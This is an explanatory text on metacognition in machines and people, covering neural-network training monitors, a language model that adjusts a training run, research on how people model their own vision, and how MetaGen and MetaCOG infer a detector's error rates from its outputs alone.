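The saving in time is better evidence for the monitor, since both networks had the same number of rules. But it doesn't show that the monitor chose the right examples to skip, because skipping any third of the updates would save time. A fairer control would skip the same number of examples at random, much as Cox and Ram ran Meta-AQUA's repairs in random order to test whether planning them helped.

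### How inflexible the monitor is

In the MetaGen paper, Berke and colleagues call the monitors in this line of work "inflexible", although several of the systems adjust their own thresholds. Suresh and Subramanian (2011) used a self-regulating criterion to select examples in *A sequential learning algorithm for meta-cognitive neuro-fuzzy inference system for classification problems*. According to *Meta-cognitive RBF Network and its Projection Based Learning algorithm for classification problems*, the strategies of PBL-McRBFN also adapt, so that the network learns coarse distinctions first and refines them later.

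The complex-valued network shows how such an adjustment works. If $\varepsilon$ is the learning threshold for magnitude and $M$ the error on the current example, the new threshold is

$$\varepsilon \leftarrow \delta\varepsilon - (1-\delta)M,$$

where $\delta$ is a constant slightly below 1. A second threshold, for phase, changes in the same way. The threshold starts high, so the network learns only from large errors. As it falls, smaller errors qualify too.

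In the brain scan example, applying this formula to the update threshold with $\delta = 0.99$ lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.488 after an update with an error of 0.7. If every update has an error of that size, the threshold falls below 0.3 after 19 updates. The scan with output $(0.7, -0.7)$, which the monitor had set aside, would then trigger an update if its output had not changed. The formula has no lower limit, so with enough updates the threshold would become negative and stop excluding anything.

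The monitor's behaviour therefore changes with experience, but only through its adjustable thresholds, which follow a formula that the designers wrote. The designers also chose what the monitor measures, which actions it can take, and the order in which it checks the rules. In the complex-valued network, the deletion test always comes first, and its thresholds do not adapt.

The adjustment also does not depend on whether the monitor's past decisions were good. If the network deletes easy examples of a rare class early on, and later updates worsen its performance on that class, the threshold formula would not make the monitor delete fewer such examples in future. Someone has to redesign the monitor to change what it measures. Subramanian, Suresh and Ruan (2015) did so in *A modified projection based learning algorithm*, which describes a revised network whose monitor tracks prediction error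 and class-wise significance.

"Inflexible" is thus too strong for the thresholds but fair for the rest of the monitor. In the MetaCOG paper, Berke and colleagues dropped the word and wrote more accurately of "engineering (rather than learning)" a metacognition. A monitor with learned content might represent that this network tends to mistake early-stage patients for healthy people. McNN's monitor has nowhere to store that information. It calculates its four measures afresh for each example. The hidden units reflect what the network has learned about brain scans but contain no record of its typical mistakes.

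These monitors need the correct labels, which is the more important difference for the motorcycle video. McNN's rules compare the predicted label with the correct one, and the other three measures also depend on knowing the correct class. This is an advantage during training, because a confident mistake can't cause the monitor to delete the example. After training, there are no more labels, so the monitor can't work. It also has to add units and change weights inside the network, so it could not help the buyer of a closed detector.

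### A language model in charge of a training run

A current design keeps the fixed measurements and actions but replaces the rules that connect them with a language model. In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) use GPT-5.4 to control the settings for another model's training run. The training run is the object level, and GPT-5.4 is the meta level.

At regular intervals, the manager receives the current settings, a history of its earlier decisions, and measurements from the run, such as the error on training examples and on held-out ones. It can leave everything unchanged or adjust certain settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how large each update is. It records the predicted effect of each change so that it can compare the prediction with later measurements. A smaller language model turns the decision into a structured command, and a conventional program checks that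 the command keeps each setting within the range and maximum change per step set by the designers. The manager can't alter the model's weights directly, rewrite the training code or redefine the task.

McNN's monitor selects individual examples, while this one adjusts the training conditions for all of them. Rao and Advani argue that separate rules for every fault become hard to manage when many faults interact. They also concede that when designers know the fault and its remedy in advance, a hand-written controller is simpler, uses fewer resources and is probably more reliable.

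Rao and Advani tested the manager on faults they had created on purpose, running each condition three times. In one experiment they trained a small language model on 2,000 children's stories instead of 20,000, so that it would memorise them. Without the manager, the model's error on held-out stories fell at first and then climbed to 1.97. With the manager, it ended at 0.90, 54% lower. The same model trained on all 20,000 stories reached 0.66. The manager made only nine changes in response to 57 requests across the three runs. These were mainly standard remedies for memorisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Rao and Advani point out that stopping the training early, a common fixed rule, could also have limited the damage.

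The other experiment is a stronger test because its two conditions required opposite remedies. A simulated robot arm had to learn to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the "aggressive" condition, the settings encouraged large updates and a lot of exploration, and collisions were penalised only lightly. In the "conservative" condition, the arm learned slowly and was heavily penalised for collisions. The table shows how often the arm reached the target safely after training.

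| Starting settings | Without the manager | With the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 12.1% | 76.4% |
| Conservative | 41.3% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary | 69.5% | – |

The manager had the same instructions in both conditions. The learning rate for the arm's policy started 100 times higher in one condition than in the other, and the manager raised the lower rate and lowered the higher one until they were in almost the same range. But it did not simply restore the ordinary settings. In the aggressive condition, for example, it raised the collision penalty from 1 to 10, twice the ordinary value.

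These results show that the manager can rescue a badly configured run, but not that a language model is necessary. The starting settings were so far off that a simple rule might also have worked, such as moving every setting back towards its usual value whenever progress stalls. Using the ordinary settings from the start would have given about 70%. Rao and Advani did not compare the manager with a hand-written controller or one trained for the purpose, and they say their experiments don't establish an advantage over either.

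The manager is harder to classify than McNN. Its designers chose the measurements, actions and limits, and the language model's weights never change. But they did not specify which measurement should lead to which action, and the history gives the manager some information about how the current run responds to its changes. Rao and Advani tested the history's value by withholding it in one aggressive run. The manager then intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had the history. It kept cutting exploration and raising the collision penalty before the effects of its earlier changes could show. The arm reached the target safely 65.6% of the time, about 11 percentage points less often than with the history. The comparison removes only what the manager has learned from experience, but one run is not enough to establish how much the history is worth.

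## Why people are thought to learn a model of their own vision

McNN's monitor needs the correct label for every example. People rarely get correct labels for what they see, yet they know a good deal about how their eyesight misleads them. Drivers, for example, don't brake for what looks like water on a hot road. In *Core knowledge, visual illusions, and the discovery of the self*, Berke and Jara-Ettinger (2024) propose that people learn a model of their own vision by comparing what they see with basic expectations about how objects behave. They argue from examples rather than experiments, in a short commentary on the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's 2022 book *What Babies Know*.

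### The argument from illusions

People have access only to the results of their vision, not to the process that produces them, and a wrong result can look as convincing as a right one. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argue that what people know or want does not change what they see. For example, two equal lines in an illusion still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If both claims are right, people can't change what they see but can draw different conclusions from it, like someone using a detector they can't modify.

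In an experiment consistent with this view, Mihali and colleagues explained to participants how a visual illusion worked, then asked them in some blocks what they saw and in others what they believed was on the screen. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) reports that only the answers about belief reflected the explanation.

To recognise an illusion, people need something to check the percept against. Berke and Jara-Ettinger propose that they use core knowledge, a set of expectations about the world that appear very early in life. Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, in *Core knowledge* (2007), and Susan Carey, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), argue that these expectations are innate. Infants expect an object to hold together as it moves, to follow a continuous path, and to affect other objects only by touching them.

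Illusions violate these expectations. The artist Felice Varini painted curves across a group of Swiss houses so that, from one spot, they look like circles floating in the air. From a few steps to the side, the circles seem to break apart. A viewer could infer either that moving made solid objects break apart or that the circles were never there. Berke and Jara-Ettinger argue that people keep their expectations about objects and conclude that their sight was wrong. After enough such cases, people can form more general beliefs, such as that sight is less reliable at a distance or in poor light. These beliefs are metarepresentations because they describe the person's own vision.

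Berke and Jara-Ettinger argue that an animal would need more than core knowledge to learn a model of its own vision. It would also need the capacity for metarepresentation and a way to learn from mismatches between its core knowledge and what it sees. They therefore expect metacognition to be rarer among species than core knowledge. They cite MetaCOG as proof that this kind of learning is possible.

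The resulting model can leave out almost everything about how vision works. In *Internal models of visual search are rich, person-specific, and mostly accurate*, Mazor, Siegel and Tenenbaum describe mental models in general as simplified representations accurate enough to give useful predictions. "I see badly at a distance" is such a model, and it leaves out the retina, just as a detector's miss rate for motorcycles leaves out the weights of its network.

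The proposal extends an older idea in psychology, that people infer what goes on in their own minds instead of observing it. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with plausible theories about what causes such choices. Alison Gopnik made a similar case about children in *How we know our minds* (1993). Many three-year-olds who open a sweet box and find pencils say that they had expected pencils, and that another child would expect them too. Gopnik argued that children apply one theory of mind to themselves and to others. The evidence in both papers concerns beliefs and reasons, so it supports the claim about vision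 only indirectly.

One objection is that core knowledge may not be separate from vision. Scholl (2024), in *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge*, suggests that some of it may be identical to known mechanisms of visual perception and attention. Carey's commentary on Spelke's book also classes core knowledge as perception rather than thought. If so, people would be checking one part of their vision against another. This could still work as long as the two parts don't make the same mistakes, but the standard would be less independent than the argument implies.

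### How people decide that something is absent

Someone who sees no motorcycle can conclude that there is none only if they would probably have seen one. This makes judgements of absence a good test of what people know about their own vision. The detector in the earlier example had a miss rate $m$ of 60% for motorcycles and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 5%. If a motorcycle was as likely as not to begin with, then after one frame without a motorcycle report

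$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{1-f}{(1-f)+m} = \frac{0.95}{0.95+0.60} \approx 0.61.$$

If the miss rate were 5%, the same failure to detect anything would make absence 95% likely. Mazor argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* that people need a simplified model of their own cognition to make such judgements.

Mazor and Fleming, in *Efficient search termination without task experience*, tested whether people have this knowledge before they start a task. They asked 1,187 people to look for a red dot on a screen. When all the other items are blue dots, people find a red dot at once, however many blue ones there are. When the others are blue dots and red squares, each extra item slows the search. People also quickly decide that a red dot is missing from an all-blue display, but in a normal experiment with hundreds of trials they could have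 learned this from practice. So Mazor and Fleming gave each person only 12 trials and left the red dot out of the first four. The participants had practised only with the letters T and L.

In those first four trials, each extra item added about 18 milliseconds to the decision that the dot was absent from a mixed display, but only 0.15 milliseconds for an all-blue one. The difference appeared on the first trial, and the all-blue searches did not improve later. In a second experiment with 887 people, the easier display consisted of red squares, so the dot differed only in shape. The advantage was smaller, with each extra item adding 8 milliseconds in the easier display and 20 in the harder one. Afterwards, 83 participants ranked the shape search as harder, even though extra items had slowed them less in that search, so they had evidently used knowledge they could not report.

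People might see at a glance that everything is blue, without any knowledge of their own vision. Mazor and Fleming reply that the glance is informative only if the visual system somehow represents that a red item would have stood out. But they accept that a threshold on the activity of certain neurons could be enough. Such a threshold would be a very minimal self-model, and evolution could have set it. The experiment rules out learning during the task, but it can't distinguish learning over a lifetime from a monitor that people are born with.

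People's explicit predictions are less accurate. Mazor and colleagues asked participants how long they would take to find various targets and then timed them. The average correlation between a person's predictions and their actual times was 0.44 for letters from an unfamiliar alphabet, but only 0.10 in another experiment, in which search times varied less. Participants expected each extra item to slow a search for a distinctive colour by about 18 milliseconds, but it made no difference. *Prospective search time estimates reveal the strengths and limits of internal models* (2023), the published account of this research, covers six experiments and is more cautious than the earlier title. It concludes that people are biased towards assuming that they search item by item, and that they have little or no insight into some large effects, such as how much a target's similarity to the other items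 matters.

### Evidence that the model is learned

If people learn the model from their own experience, it should fit them better than it fits others. Mazor and colleagues tested this by comparing each participant's predictions with the search times of another participant chosen at random, instead of their own. In one experiment, the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. In the other, it fell only from 0.44 to 0.41, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model seems to be partly personal, but most of what people knew about the unfamiliar letters would have applied to anyone.

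*Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, by Schipper and Mazor, gives more direct evidence by using a case where people's beliefs about their vision are wrong. In the study, 214 people looked for a letter in flickering noise. The letters were slightly easier to detect when the display was small, but only 38 participants realised this, and 92 believed the opposite. Participants were more confident with small displays when they correctly reported a letter (0.83 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), but more confident with large displays when they correctly reported that there was no letter (0.78 against 0.76). Their confidence in absence thus followed their mistaken belief about how visible a letter would have been.

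This mistaken pattern faded over the four blocks of the experiment, which Schipper and Mazor interpret as people learning about their own perception. But the effect of size on confidence also shrank when a letter was present, which their theory doesn't explain. Participants also received feedback after every trial, so they had the right answers available for anything they learned. Berke and Jara-Ettinger's account requires people to learn from violated expectations, which this experiment doesn't test.

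People may also differ in how much they use such beliefs. In *Beliefs About Perception Shape Perceptual Inference*, Mazor, Moran and Press hid parts of similar displays behind black pixels. Across three experiments with over 700 people, some consistently took longer to decide that a letter was absent when more of the display was hidden, while others consistently took less time. In their model, these differences come from how much people take expected visibility into account, not from how well they see.

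Another possible source for the model is other people. Wang, Musz and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Theory of Vision in Congenitally Blind and Sighted Adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education and 20 younger sighted adults. Participants heard short stories in which one person glanced or stared at another from close by, across the street or the far end of the block. They then rated how likely the observer was to notice features ranging from a pea-sized mole to a T-shirt. Wang and colleagues modelled the ratings with a quantity $v$, the visibility of a feature:

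$$\log v = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(\text{distance}) + \beta_2 \log(\text{size}) + \beta_3 t,$$

where $t$ is −1 for a glance and 1 for a stare. The table gives the average weights for each group.

| | Blind | Sighted, similar age | Sighted, younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ($\beta_1$) | −0.12 | −0.36 | −0.26 |
| Size ($\beta_2$) | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Looking time ($\beta_3$) | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

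All three groups knew that things are harder to see when they are farther away, and easier to see when they are larger or viewed for longer. The blind participants gave distance and size less weight and overestimated how much people can see. Wang and colleagues suggest that language conveys the structure of the theory and that visual experience adjusts its numerical values. If so, sighted people might know that distant objects are hard to make out because someone told them, without ever having noticed a visual error of their own. But first-hand experience seemed to matter for the numerical values, which would include an error rate.

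### Errors that people fail to notice

A person can know about a fault in their perception and still not allow for it. Dijkstra and colleagues asked participants to detect a faint striped pattern in noise, sometimes while imagining the same pattern. Imagining it made them more likely to report that it was there. Anyone aware of this tendency should have been less confident in those reports and more confident when reporting no pattern.

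In two experiments, with 102 and 111 people, participants did not adjust their confidence for the effect. A model of their ratings showed that the thresholds for high confidence had moved along with the threshold for reporting a pattern. Simpler comparisons of average confidence were less clear, with no significant effect in the first experiment and slightly higher confidence in "present" reports in the second. Yet when asked afterwards, participants in the second experiment tended to realise that imagining the pattern had made them more likely to report it, with an average answer of 68 on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant much more likely. Like the spy in Nelson and Narens's scheme, this knowledge had no influence on what it described, and the answers did not correlate with the size of the effect on each person or with their confidence during the task.

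Some people don't notice even severe damage to their sight. In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues review studies of patients who had lost half their field of vision, usually after a stroke. Between 19% and 88% were unaware of the loss, depending partly on how soon researchers tested them. In a study of 153 people with macular degeneration, a disease that damages the centre of the retina, 56% were unaware of their blind spots, some of which were as large as a hand held at arm's length.

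Michel and colleagues argue that noticing a deficit takes three steps: forming an expectation of normal vision, comparing it with what one sees, and judging the mismatch. Berke and Jara-Ettinger describe a similar process, so the patients don't refute their argument, but they do show how easily the process can fail. Slow diseases let people adapt, for example by moving their heads more, which reduces the mismatch that would have alerted them. Many patients discover the problem only when they fail a test they expected to pass.

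A mismatch also doesn't show what caused it. Michel and colleagues describe a man who had lost all colour vision without realising it. When his doctors showed him coloured objects that looked grey to him, he blamed the lighting. He still knew what colour spinach should be, so what he saw violated a firm expectation, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the one Berke and Jara-Ettinger's argument requires.

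### From people to machines

The evidence best supports the claim that people have a rough model of their own vision, which they use when judging that something is absent. The evidence that they learn this model is weaker, and none of these experiments shows them learning it from core knowledge alone. People can also check what they see by moving closer, touching it or asking a friend, so their success doesn't establish that a machine could succeed with only percepts and a few expectations.

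However, MetaCOG doesn't depend on whether people learn a model of their own vision or are born with one. Researchers can judge its estimated error rates by comparing them with a detector's true ones, and a machine could learn such a model even if people are born with theirs.

The psychology suggests that a designer without labels can check a detector against an assumption such as object permanence, which can do for a program what core knowledge is supposed to do for an infant. Scholl's worry about vision checking itself has less force here, because the designer puts the assumption outside the detector. The man who blamed the lighting is a more serious warning, because the program also needs some basis for attributing a mismatch to the detector and not to the scene. It may not detect an error that never conflicts with its assumptions, just as a patient doesn't notice a slowly growing blind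 spot. A designer can make the program use its estimated error rates in every judgement, which easily avoids the failure that Dijkstra and colleagues found.

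## How a detector's error rates are inferred from its outputs alone

When a detector reports a motorcycle in four frames of a video but not in the other six, a program that assumes object permanence can infer that the detector was wrong in some frames, but not which ones. The program could use the detector's error rates to infer whether there was a motorcycle, or use the true scene to count the errors, but MetaGen, the earlier of the two models from Berke's group, is given neither. It estimates both together by looking for combinations of error rates and scenes that would make the detector's reports likely.

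### A table of error rates

MetaGen's metarepresentation is a table with a row for each category of object and two columns, one for the miss rate and one for the false-alarm rate. A detector with five categories therefore has a table of ten numbers. Berke and colleagues treat this table, $v$, as a description of how the detector turns scenes into percepts. If $w$ is the set of categories really in the scene and $x$ is the set that the detector reports for one frame, then for each category $c$

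$$\Pr(c \in x) = \begin{cases} 1 - M_c & \text{if } c \in w,\\ FA_c & \text{if } c \notin w,\end{cases}$$

where $M_c$ is the miss rate and $FA_c$ the false-alarm rate. The detector described at the start misses 60% of motorcycles and reports a nonexistent car half the time. In a street with a motorcycle and no car, the chance that a frame contains a car report and no motorcycle report is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, so three frames in ten would be wrong on both counts.

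Under the rule, a percept omits positions, confidence scores and the number of objects of each kind, so a street with three cars counts the same as a street with one.

### Why several views of one scene help

Suppose the program saw only one frame of each scene and half of all scenes contained a car. A detector with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 40% would report a car in 65% of the frames, because $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$. A detector with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 60% would also report a car in 65% of the frames. The program could not tell the two detectors apart, however many scenes it saw.

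With ten frames of each scene, the system could tell the two detectors apart from their outputs alone. The first detector would report a car in about nine of the ten frames when there is one and in about four when there isn't, so the scenes would fall into two distinct groups. The second would report a car in about seven frames when there is one and about six when there isn't, so the groups would mostly overlap.

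Error rates can be inferred from outputs alone only if the scene stays the same. If cars could appear and vanish between frames, any sequence of reports could have come from a perfect detector, since the car might have been there in exactly the frames where it was reported. MetaGen assumes object permanence, so it attributes every disagreement between frames to detector error.

Berke and colleagues illustrate the inference with a detector of geometric shapes. From three views of one scene, it reports a cone and a cylinder, then a cone, a cylinder and a sphere, and then only a cone. A good explanation is that the scene contained a cone and a cylinder, the detector missed the cylinder once, and the sphere was a false alarm. The program should therefore raise its estimates of the miss rate for cylinders and the false-alarm rate for spheres. It should lower its estimates of the miss rate for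 cones, which the detector found every time, and the false-alarm rates for cubes and prisms, which the detector never reported. But the sphere might have been real and missed twice, so the program has to weigh the possible explanations by their probability.

### The joint posterior

After $T$ scenes, the program has $T$ sets of percepts, $o_1$ to $o_T$. It needs the joint posterior, which is the probability of each combination of a table and a list of scenes, given those percepts. By Bayes' rule,

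$$\Pr(v, w_1, \dots, w_T \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \propto \Pr(v) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(o_t \mid w_t, v)\,\Pr(w_t).$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The term $\Pr(v)$ is the prior distribution over the table, before the program has received any percepts. Each rate has a Beta distribution, which covers quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 2 and 10. Its mean is about 0.17, and the probability of a rate above 0.5 is only about 0.006. The prior for scenes, $\Pr(w_t)$, allows between one and five objects, makes small numbers more likely, and treats all categories alike. The remaining term, $\Pr(o_t \mid w_t, v)$, is the product of the probabilities given by the rule for percepts, taken over every category and frame of the scene.

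Each scene has its own $w_t$, but the same $v$ appears in the term for every scene. What the program infers about the detector from one scene therefore affects how it interprets the next.

### An example with two possible detectors

In this example, the only category is cars, and half of all scenes contain a car. The program sees five frames of each scene. To keep the arithmetic short, the detector has only two possible tables of error rates, which are equally likely at first. Detector A misses 10% of cars and has a false-alarm rate of 40%. Detector B misses 40% of cars and has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

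The detector reports a car in all five frames of the first scene, in one frame of the second and in three frames of the third. The table below gives the probability of these reports in those particular frames. The last column is the average of the two before it, because a car is as likely to be present as absent.

| Reports | Detector | If a car is present | If no car is present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
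| 5 of 5 | A | $0.9^5 = 0.59049$ | $0.4^5 = 0.01024$ | 0.30037 |
| 5 of 5 | B | $0.6^5 = 0.07776$ | $0.1^5 = 0.00001$ | 0.03889 |
| 1 of 5 | A | $0.9 \times 0.1^4 = 0.00009$ | $0.4 \times 0.6^4 = 0.05184$ | 0.02597 |
| 1 of 5 | B | $0.6 \times 0.4^4 = 0.01536$ | $0.1 \times 0.9^4 = 0.06561$ | 0.04049 |
| 3 of 5 | A | $0.9^3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.00729$ | $0.4^3 \times 0.6^2 = 0.02304$ | 0.01517 |
| 3 of 5 | B | $0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 = 0.03456$ | $0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.00081$ | 0.01769 |

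The first scene favours A by $0.30037 / 0.03889 \approx 7.7$ to 1, because five reports in a row are common for A when there is a car, whereas B would usually have missed it at least once. The second scene slightly favours B, with a ratio of $0.02597 / 0.04049 \approx 0.64$, because A would typically produce two false alarms in five frames with no car, not one. Together, the scenes give odds of $7.7 \times 0.64$, or about 5 to 1, for A.

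In the third scene, a majority vote would accept the car. The program instead weights each detector's figures by the odds it has learned:

$$\Pr(\text{car}) = \frac{5 \times 0.00729 + 1 \times 0.03456}{5 \times (0.00729 + 0.02304) + 1 \times (0.03456 + 0.00081)} = \frac{0.07101}{0.18702} \approx 0.38.$$

The program therefore concludes that there is probably no car. The probability of a car would be 0.24 if the program were certain that it had detector A, and 0.98 if it were certain that it had detector B. If the third scene had come first, when the odds were still even, the probability would have been 0.64 and the program would have concluded that there probably was a car. The two earlier scenes changed its conclusion, even though it was never told what they contained.

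The third scene lowers the odds to about 4.2 to 1, because three reports out of five are slightly more likely from B than from A.

### The particle filter

A real error rate can take any value between 0 and 1, so the program can't list every possible table as the example does. MetaGen uses a particle filter, a method that represents a probability distribution by a collection of guesses, called particles. Each of its 100 particles contains a complete table of error rates and a guess at what was in each scene. The filter works as follows:

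1. It draws a table for each particle from the prior.
2. When the percepts from a new scene arrive, it gives each particle a guess at the scene's contents.
3. It weights each particle by how probable the percepts would be if that particle's guesses were right.
4. It draws a new set of 100 particles from the old ones, with the heavier ones more likely to be picked. Some get copied several times, and others disappear.
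5. It makes small random changes to each particle's error rates and keeps or rejects each change according to how well the new rates fit. It then returns to step 2 for the next scene.

Without step 4, most of the particles soon become useless. Elfring, Torta and van de Molengraft (2021) demonstrate this in *Particle Filters* with a simulated robot that estimates its position from the distance and direction of four landmarks. With 500 particles and no resampling, one particle had about half the total weight after the first update and practically all of it from the fifth step onwards.

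Resampling creates a new problem because copies of a particle are identical. Elfring and colleagues point out that a robot's movement partly solves this. The filter adds random noise when it predicts each movement, which spreads the copies out. But MetaGen assumes a detector's error rates never change, so there is no movement to predict and the copies would stay identical. After a few scenes, the filter might have only a handful of distinct tables left, all from the original random draw. The changes in step 5, which Berke's group calls rejuvenation, prevent this.

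Bulté, Latz and Ullmann (2018), in *A practical example for the non-linear Bayesian filtering of model parameters*, show the effect on another fixed quantity, the strength of gravity, which they estimate from ten timings of a swinging pendulum. They measure how well the filter is working by its effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, where $W_i$ is the weight of particle $i$ and the weights add up to 1. This equals the number of particles when all have equal weight, and falls to 1 when a single particle has all the weight. With 2,500 particles and no resampling, the effective sample size fell to about 20% of the original by the tenth timing. With resampling and small corrections like those in step 5, it stayed well above 1,500.

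The estimate was still 9.12 metres per second squared, when the true value there is 9.81. Bulté and colleagues suspect that whoever timed the pendulum pressed the button twice for one swing. A particle filter bases its estimate on the data and the model, so the estimate can be wrong if either is wrong, even with a healthy set of particles.

MetaGen makes its random changes with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It takes the rates one at a time, in random order, and proposes a new value that is typically about 0.1 away from the old one. Leaving the prior aside, it accepts any change that makes the percepts more probable, and sometimes accepts one that makes them less probable. In the example, a particle might contain detector A's table after the first two scenes. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the probability of the reports in those scenes from 0.0078 to 0.0107,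 so the filter would accept the change. It would accept the opposite change with a probability of $0.0078/0.0107$, or about 73%. Accepting some changes for the worse keeps the particles spread over all the plausible tables.

Once MetaGen has processed all the scenes, it averages the particles' tables to get its final estimate. Berke and colleagues use MetaGen in two ways. The online version interprets each scene as it arrives, using what the filter has learned so far. The retrospective version goes back over all the scenes with the final estimate, so it can interpret even the earliest scenes using what the filter learned later.

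Using a single averaged table discards the remaining uncertainty, which matters when the program has seen few scenes. After the three scenes of the example, the average table has a miss rate of 0.16 and a false-alarm rate of 0.34. These rates give a probability of 0.46, instead of 0.38, that the third scene contains a car. The difference shrinks as the filter's uncertainty about the table decreases.

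### MetaCOG's objects in space

MetaCOG applies the same approach to objects with positions. It represents a scene as a list of objects, each with a category and a location in a three-dimensional room. For each image, the detector outputs a list of labels, each with the position of the centre of its bounding box, the rectangle the detector draws round an object.

Knowing the camera's positions makes repeated views more informative. A chair detected in the middle of an image could be anywhere along a line running out from the camera. An image from another position gives another line, and a real chair should be where the two lines cross. Randomly scattered false alarms will rarely line up this way. Camera positions also show when an object should be visible. MetaGen treats every object as always in view, so a chair that leaves the picture looks like one the detector missed. MetaCOG can instead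 work out that the camera has turned away.

The table of error rates changes too, because a detector can make the same kind of error several times in one image. Berke and colleagues model the number of false alarms of category $c$ in an image with a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur independently at a constant average rate $\lambda_c$:

$$\Pr(k \text{ false alarms}) = \frac{\lambda_c^k e^{-\lambda_c}}{k!}.$$

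If the detector reports 0.5 nonexistent cars per image on average, 61% of images will have none, 30% will have one and 9% will have more. The false-alarm rate is now an expected number, so it can be greater than 1.

A detector can also report one real object twice, for instance by mistaking the two halves of a sofa for separate sofas. MetaCOG uses a geometric distribution for the number of times it reports an object that is in view:

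$$\Pr(k \text{ detections}) = p_c^k(1 - p_c).$$

The miss rate is the probability of no detections, $1 - p_c$. Using one parameter for both misses and repeats is convenient but unrealistic. If a detector misses 10% of chairs, the formula implies an average of nine reports per chair in view, and exactly one report only 9% of the time. The detectors that Berke's group used rarely behave like this, and MetaCOG receives at most five detections per image.

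| | MetaGen | MetaCOG |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a scene | A set of categories | Objects with categories and positions in a room |
| Detector's report | A set of labels | Labels with positions in the image |
| False alarms | At most one per category in each frame | Any number, following a Poisson distribution |
| Detections of a real object | One or none | Any number, following a geometric distribution |
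| Starting beliefs | Error rates of about 0.17 on average | One false alarm per category in each image, on average; all miss rates equally likely |
| Error rates over time | The same in every scene | Can change from scene to scene |

### Updating beliefs after each scene

MetaCOG represents each rate with a probability distribution and updates it after every scene. For $\lambda_c$ it uses a Gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers and makes the update simple when counts follow a Poisson distribution. Both parameters start at 1, which gives a mean of one false alarm per image. The standard update adds the number of false alarms to the first parameter and the number of images to the second, and the new mean is the first divided by the second. If there were 6 false alarms for cars in the 20 images of a scene, the parameters would become 7 and 21 and the mean 0.33. After another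 20 images with no false alarms for cars, the mean would be $7/41$, or 0.17.

The belief about $p_c$ is a Beta distribution that also starts with both parameters at 1, so all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely at first. Detections raise the estimate of $p_c$ and misses lower it. For example, if a chair was in view in 15 images and the detector found it in 12 of them, counting each hit and each miss once would give parameters of 13 and 4. The estimated miss rate would be $4/17$, or 0.24.

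These updates require error counts. MetaCOG has no correct answers to compare detections with, so it compares them with the scene it has inferred. It projects each inferred object onto the image to find where it should appear, then matches each detection to the nearest object of the same category, if the two are within 200 pixels of each other. Detections without a match count as false alarms, and objects without a match count as misses. Suppose MetaCOG infers a chair and a bowl, and the detector reports two chairs, one 50 pixels and the other 260 pixels from where the chair should appear, but no bowl. The nearer report counts as correct, the other as a false alarm, and the bowl as a miss.

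These counts are only as accurate as the inferred scene. If a particle wrongly includes a chair where the detector keeps reporting one, the false reports will count as correct detections. The particle's estimate of the detector's accuracy will then rise when it should fall. The filter guards against this by comparing how well particles with different scenes explain the detections.

For that comparison, MetaCOG adds up the probabilities of the different ways the objects and false alarms could have produced the detections, instead of relying on a single matching. With ten detections and ten possible sources, there are over 3.6 million ways to pair them, most of them very improbable. Berke and colleagues use a random walk that concentrates on the likely pairings, so the amount of computation grows like $N^2$ instead of $N!$.

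Finding a good scene also takes more searching than in MetaGen. In each round of rejuvenation, the program proposes adding or removing an object, then moving one, then changing the error rates. It does 200 rounds for each of 100 particles, or 20,000 rounds per scene.

What the program has learned about the detector guides these proposals. When it considers adding an object, it gives each category $c$ the weight

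$$k_c \times \frac{p_c}{1 - e^{-\lambda_c} + p_c}$$

and is more likely to pick a category with a higher weight. Here $1 - e^{-\lambda_c}$ is the chance of at least one false alarm in an image, and $k_c$ counts how often the detector reported the category in this scene. In the motorcycle video there were six car reports and four motorcycle reports. With the error rates given for that detector, the weights are $6 \times 0.9 / 1.4 = 3.9$ for a car and $4 \times 0.4 / 0.45 = 3.6$ for a motorcycle, so the program would propose the two almost equally often. This affects only where the program looks. Whether it accepts a proposed object depends on how well the new scene explains the detections.

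With one of the detectors, MetaCOG took an average of 50 seconds per scene on a cluster of 36 processors. Berke and colleagues say that they chose accuracy over speed and that fewer particles and rounds might work almost as well. For now, the method is better suited to a system that can review its images later than to a car in traffic.

### What the designers build in

MetaGen and MetaCOG learn numbers, but a good deal of what they need comes from their designers:

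- The objects in a scene don't change. MetaGen requires the same categories to be present in every frame, and MetaCOG also requires each object to stay in one place. A motorcycle driving past the camera would break MetaCOG's assumption.
- The program knows which images belong to which scene. If it treated two streets as one, every real difference between them would look like an error by the detector.
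- MetaCOG knows the position and orientation of the camera for every image.
- Two objects can't occupy the same space. MetaCOG makes a scene less probable the closer together its objects are.
- The detector's errors are independent of one another.
- The table has one false-alarm rate and one miss rate per category, and the designers chose the formulas that connect these rates with the reports.
- The designers chose the starting beliefs, and also the distance at which a detection stops counting as correct.

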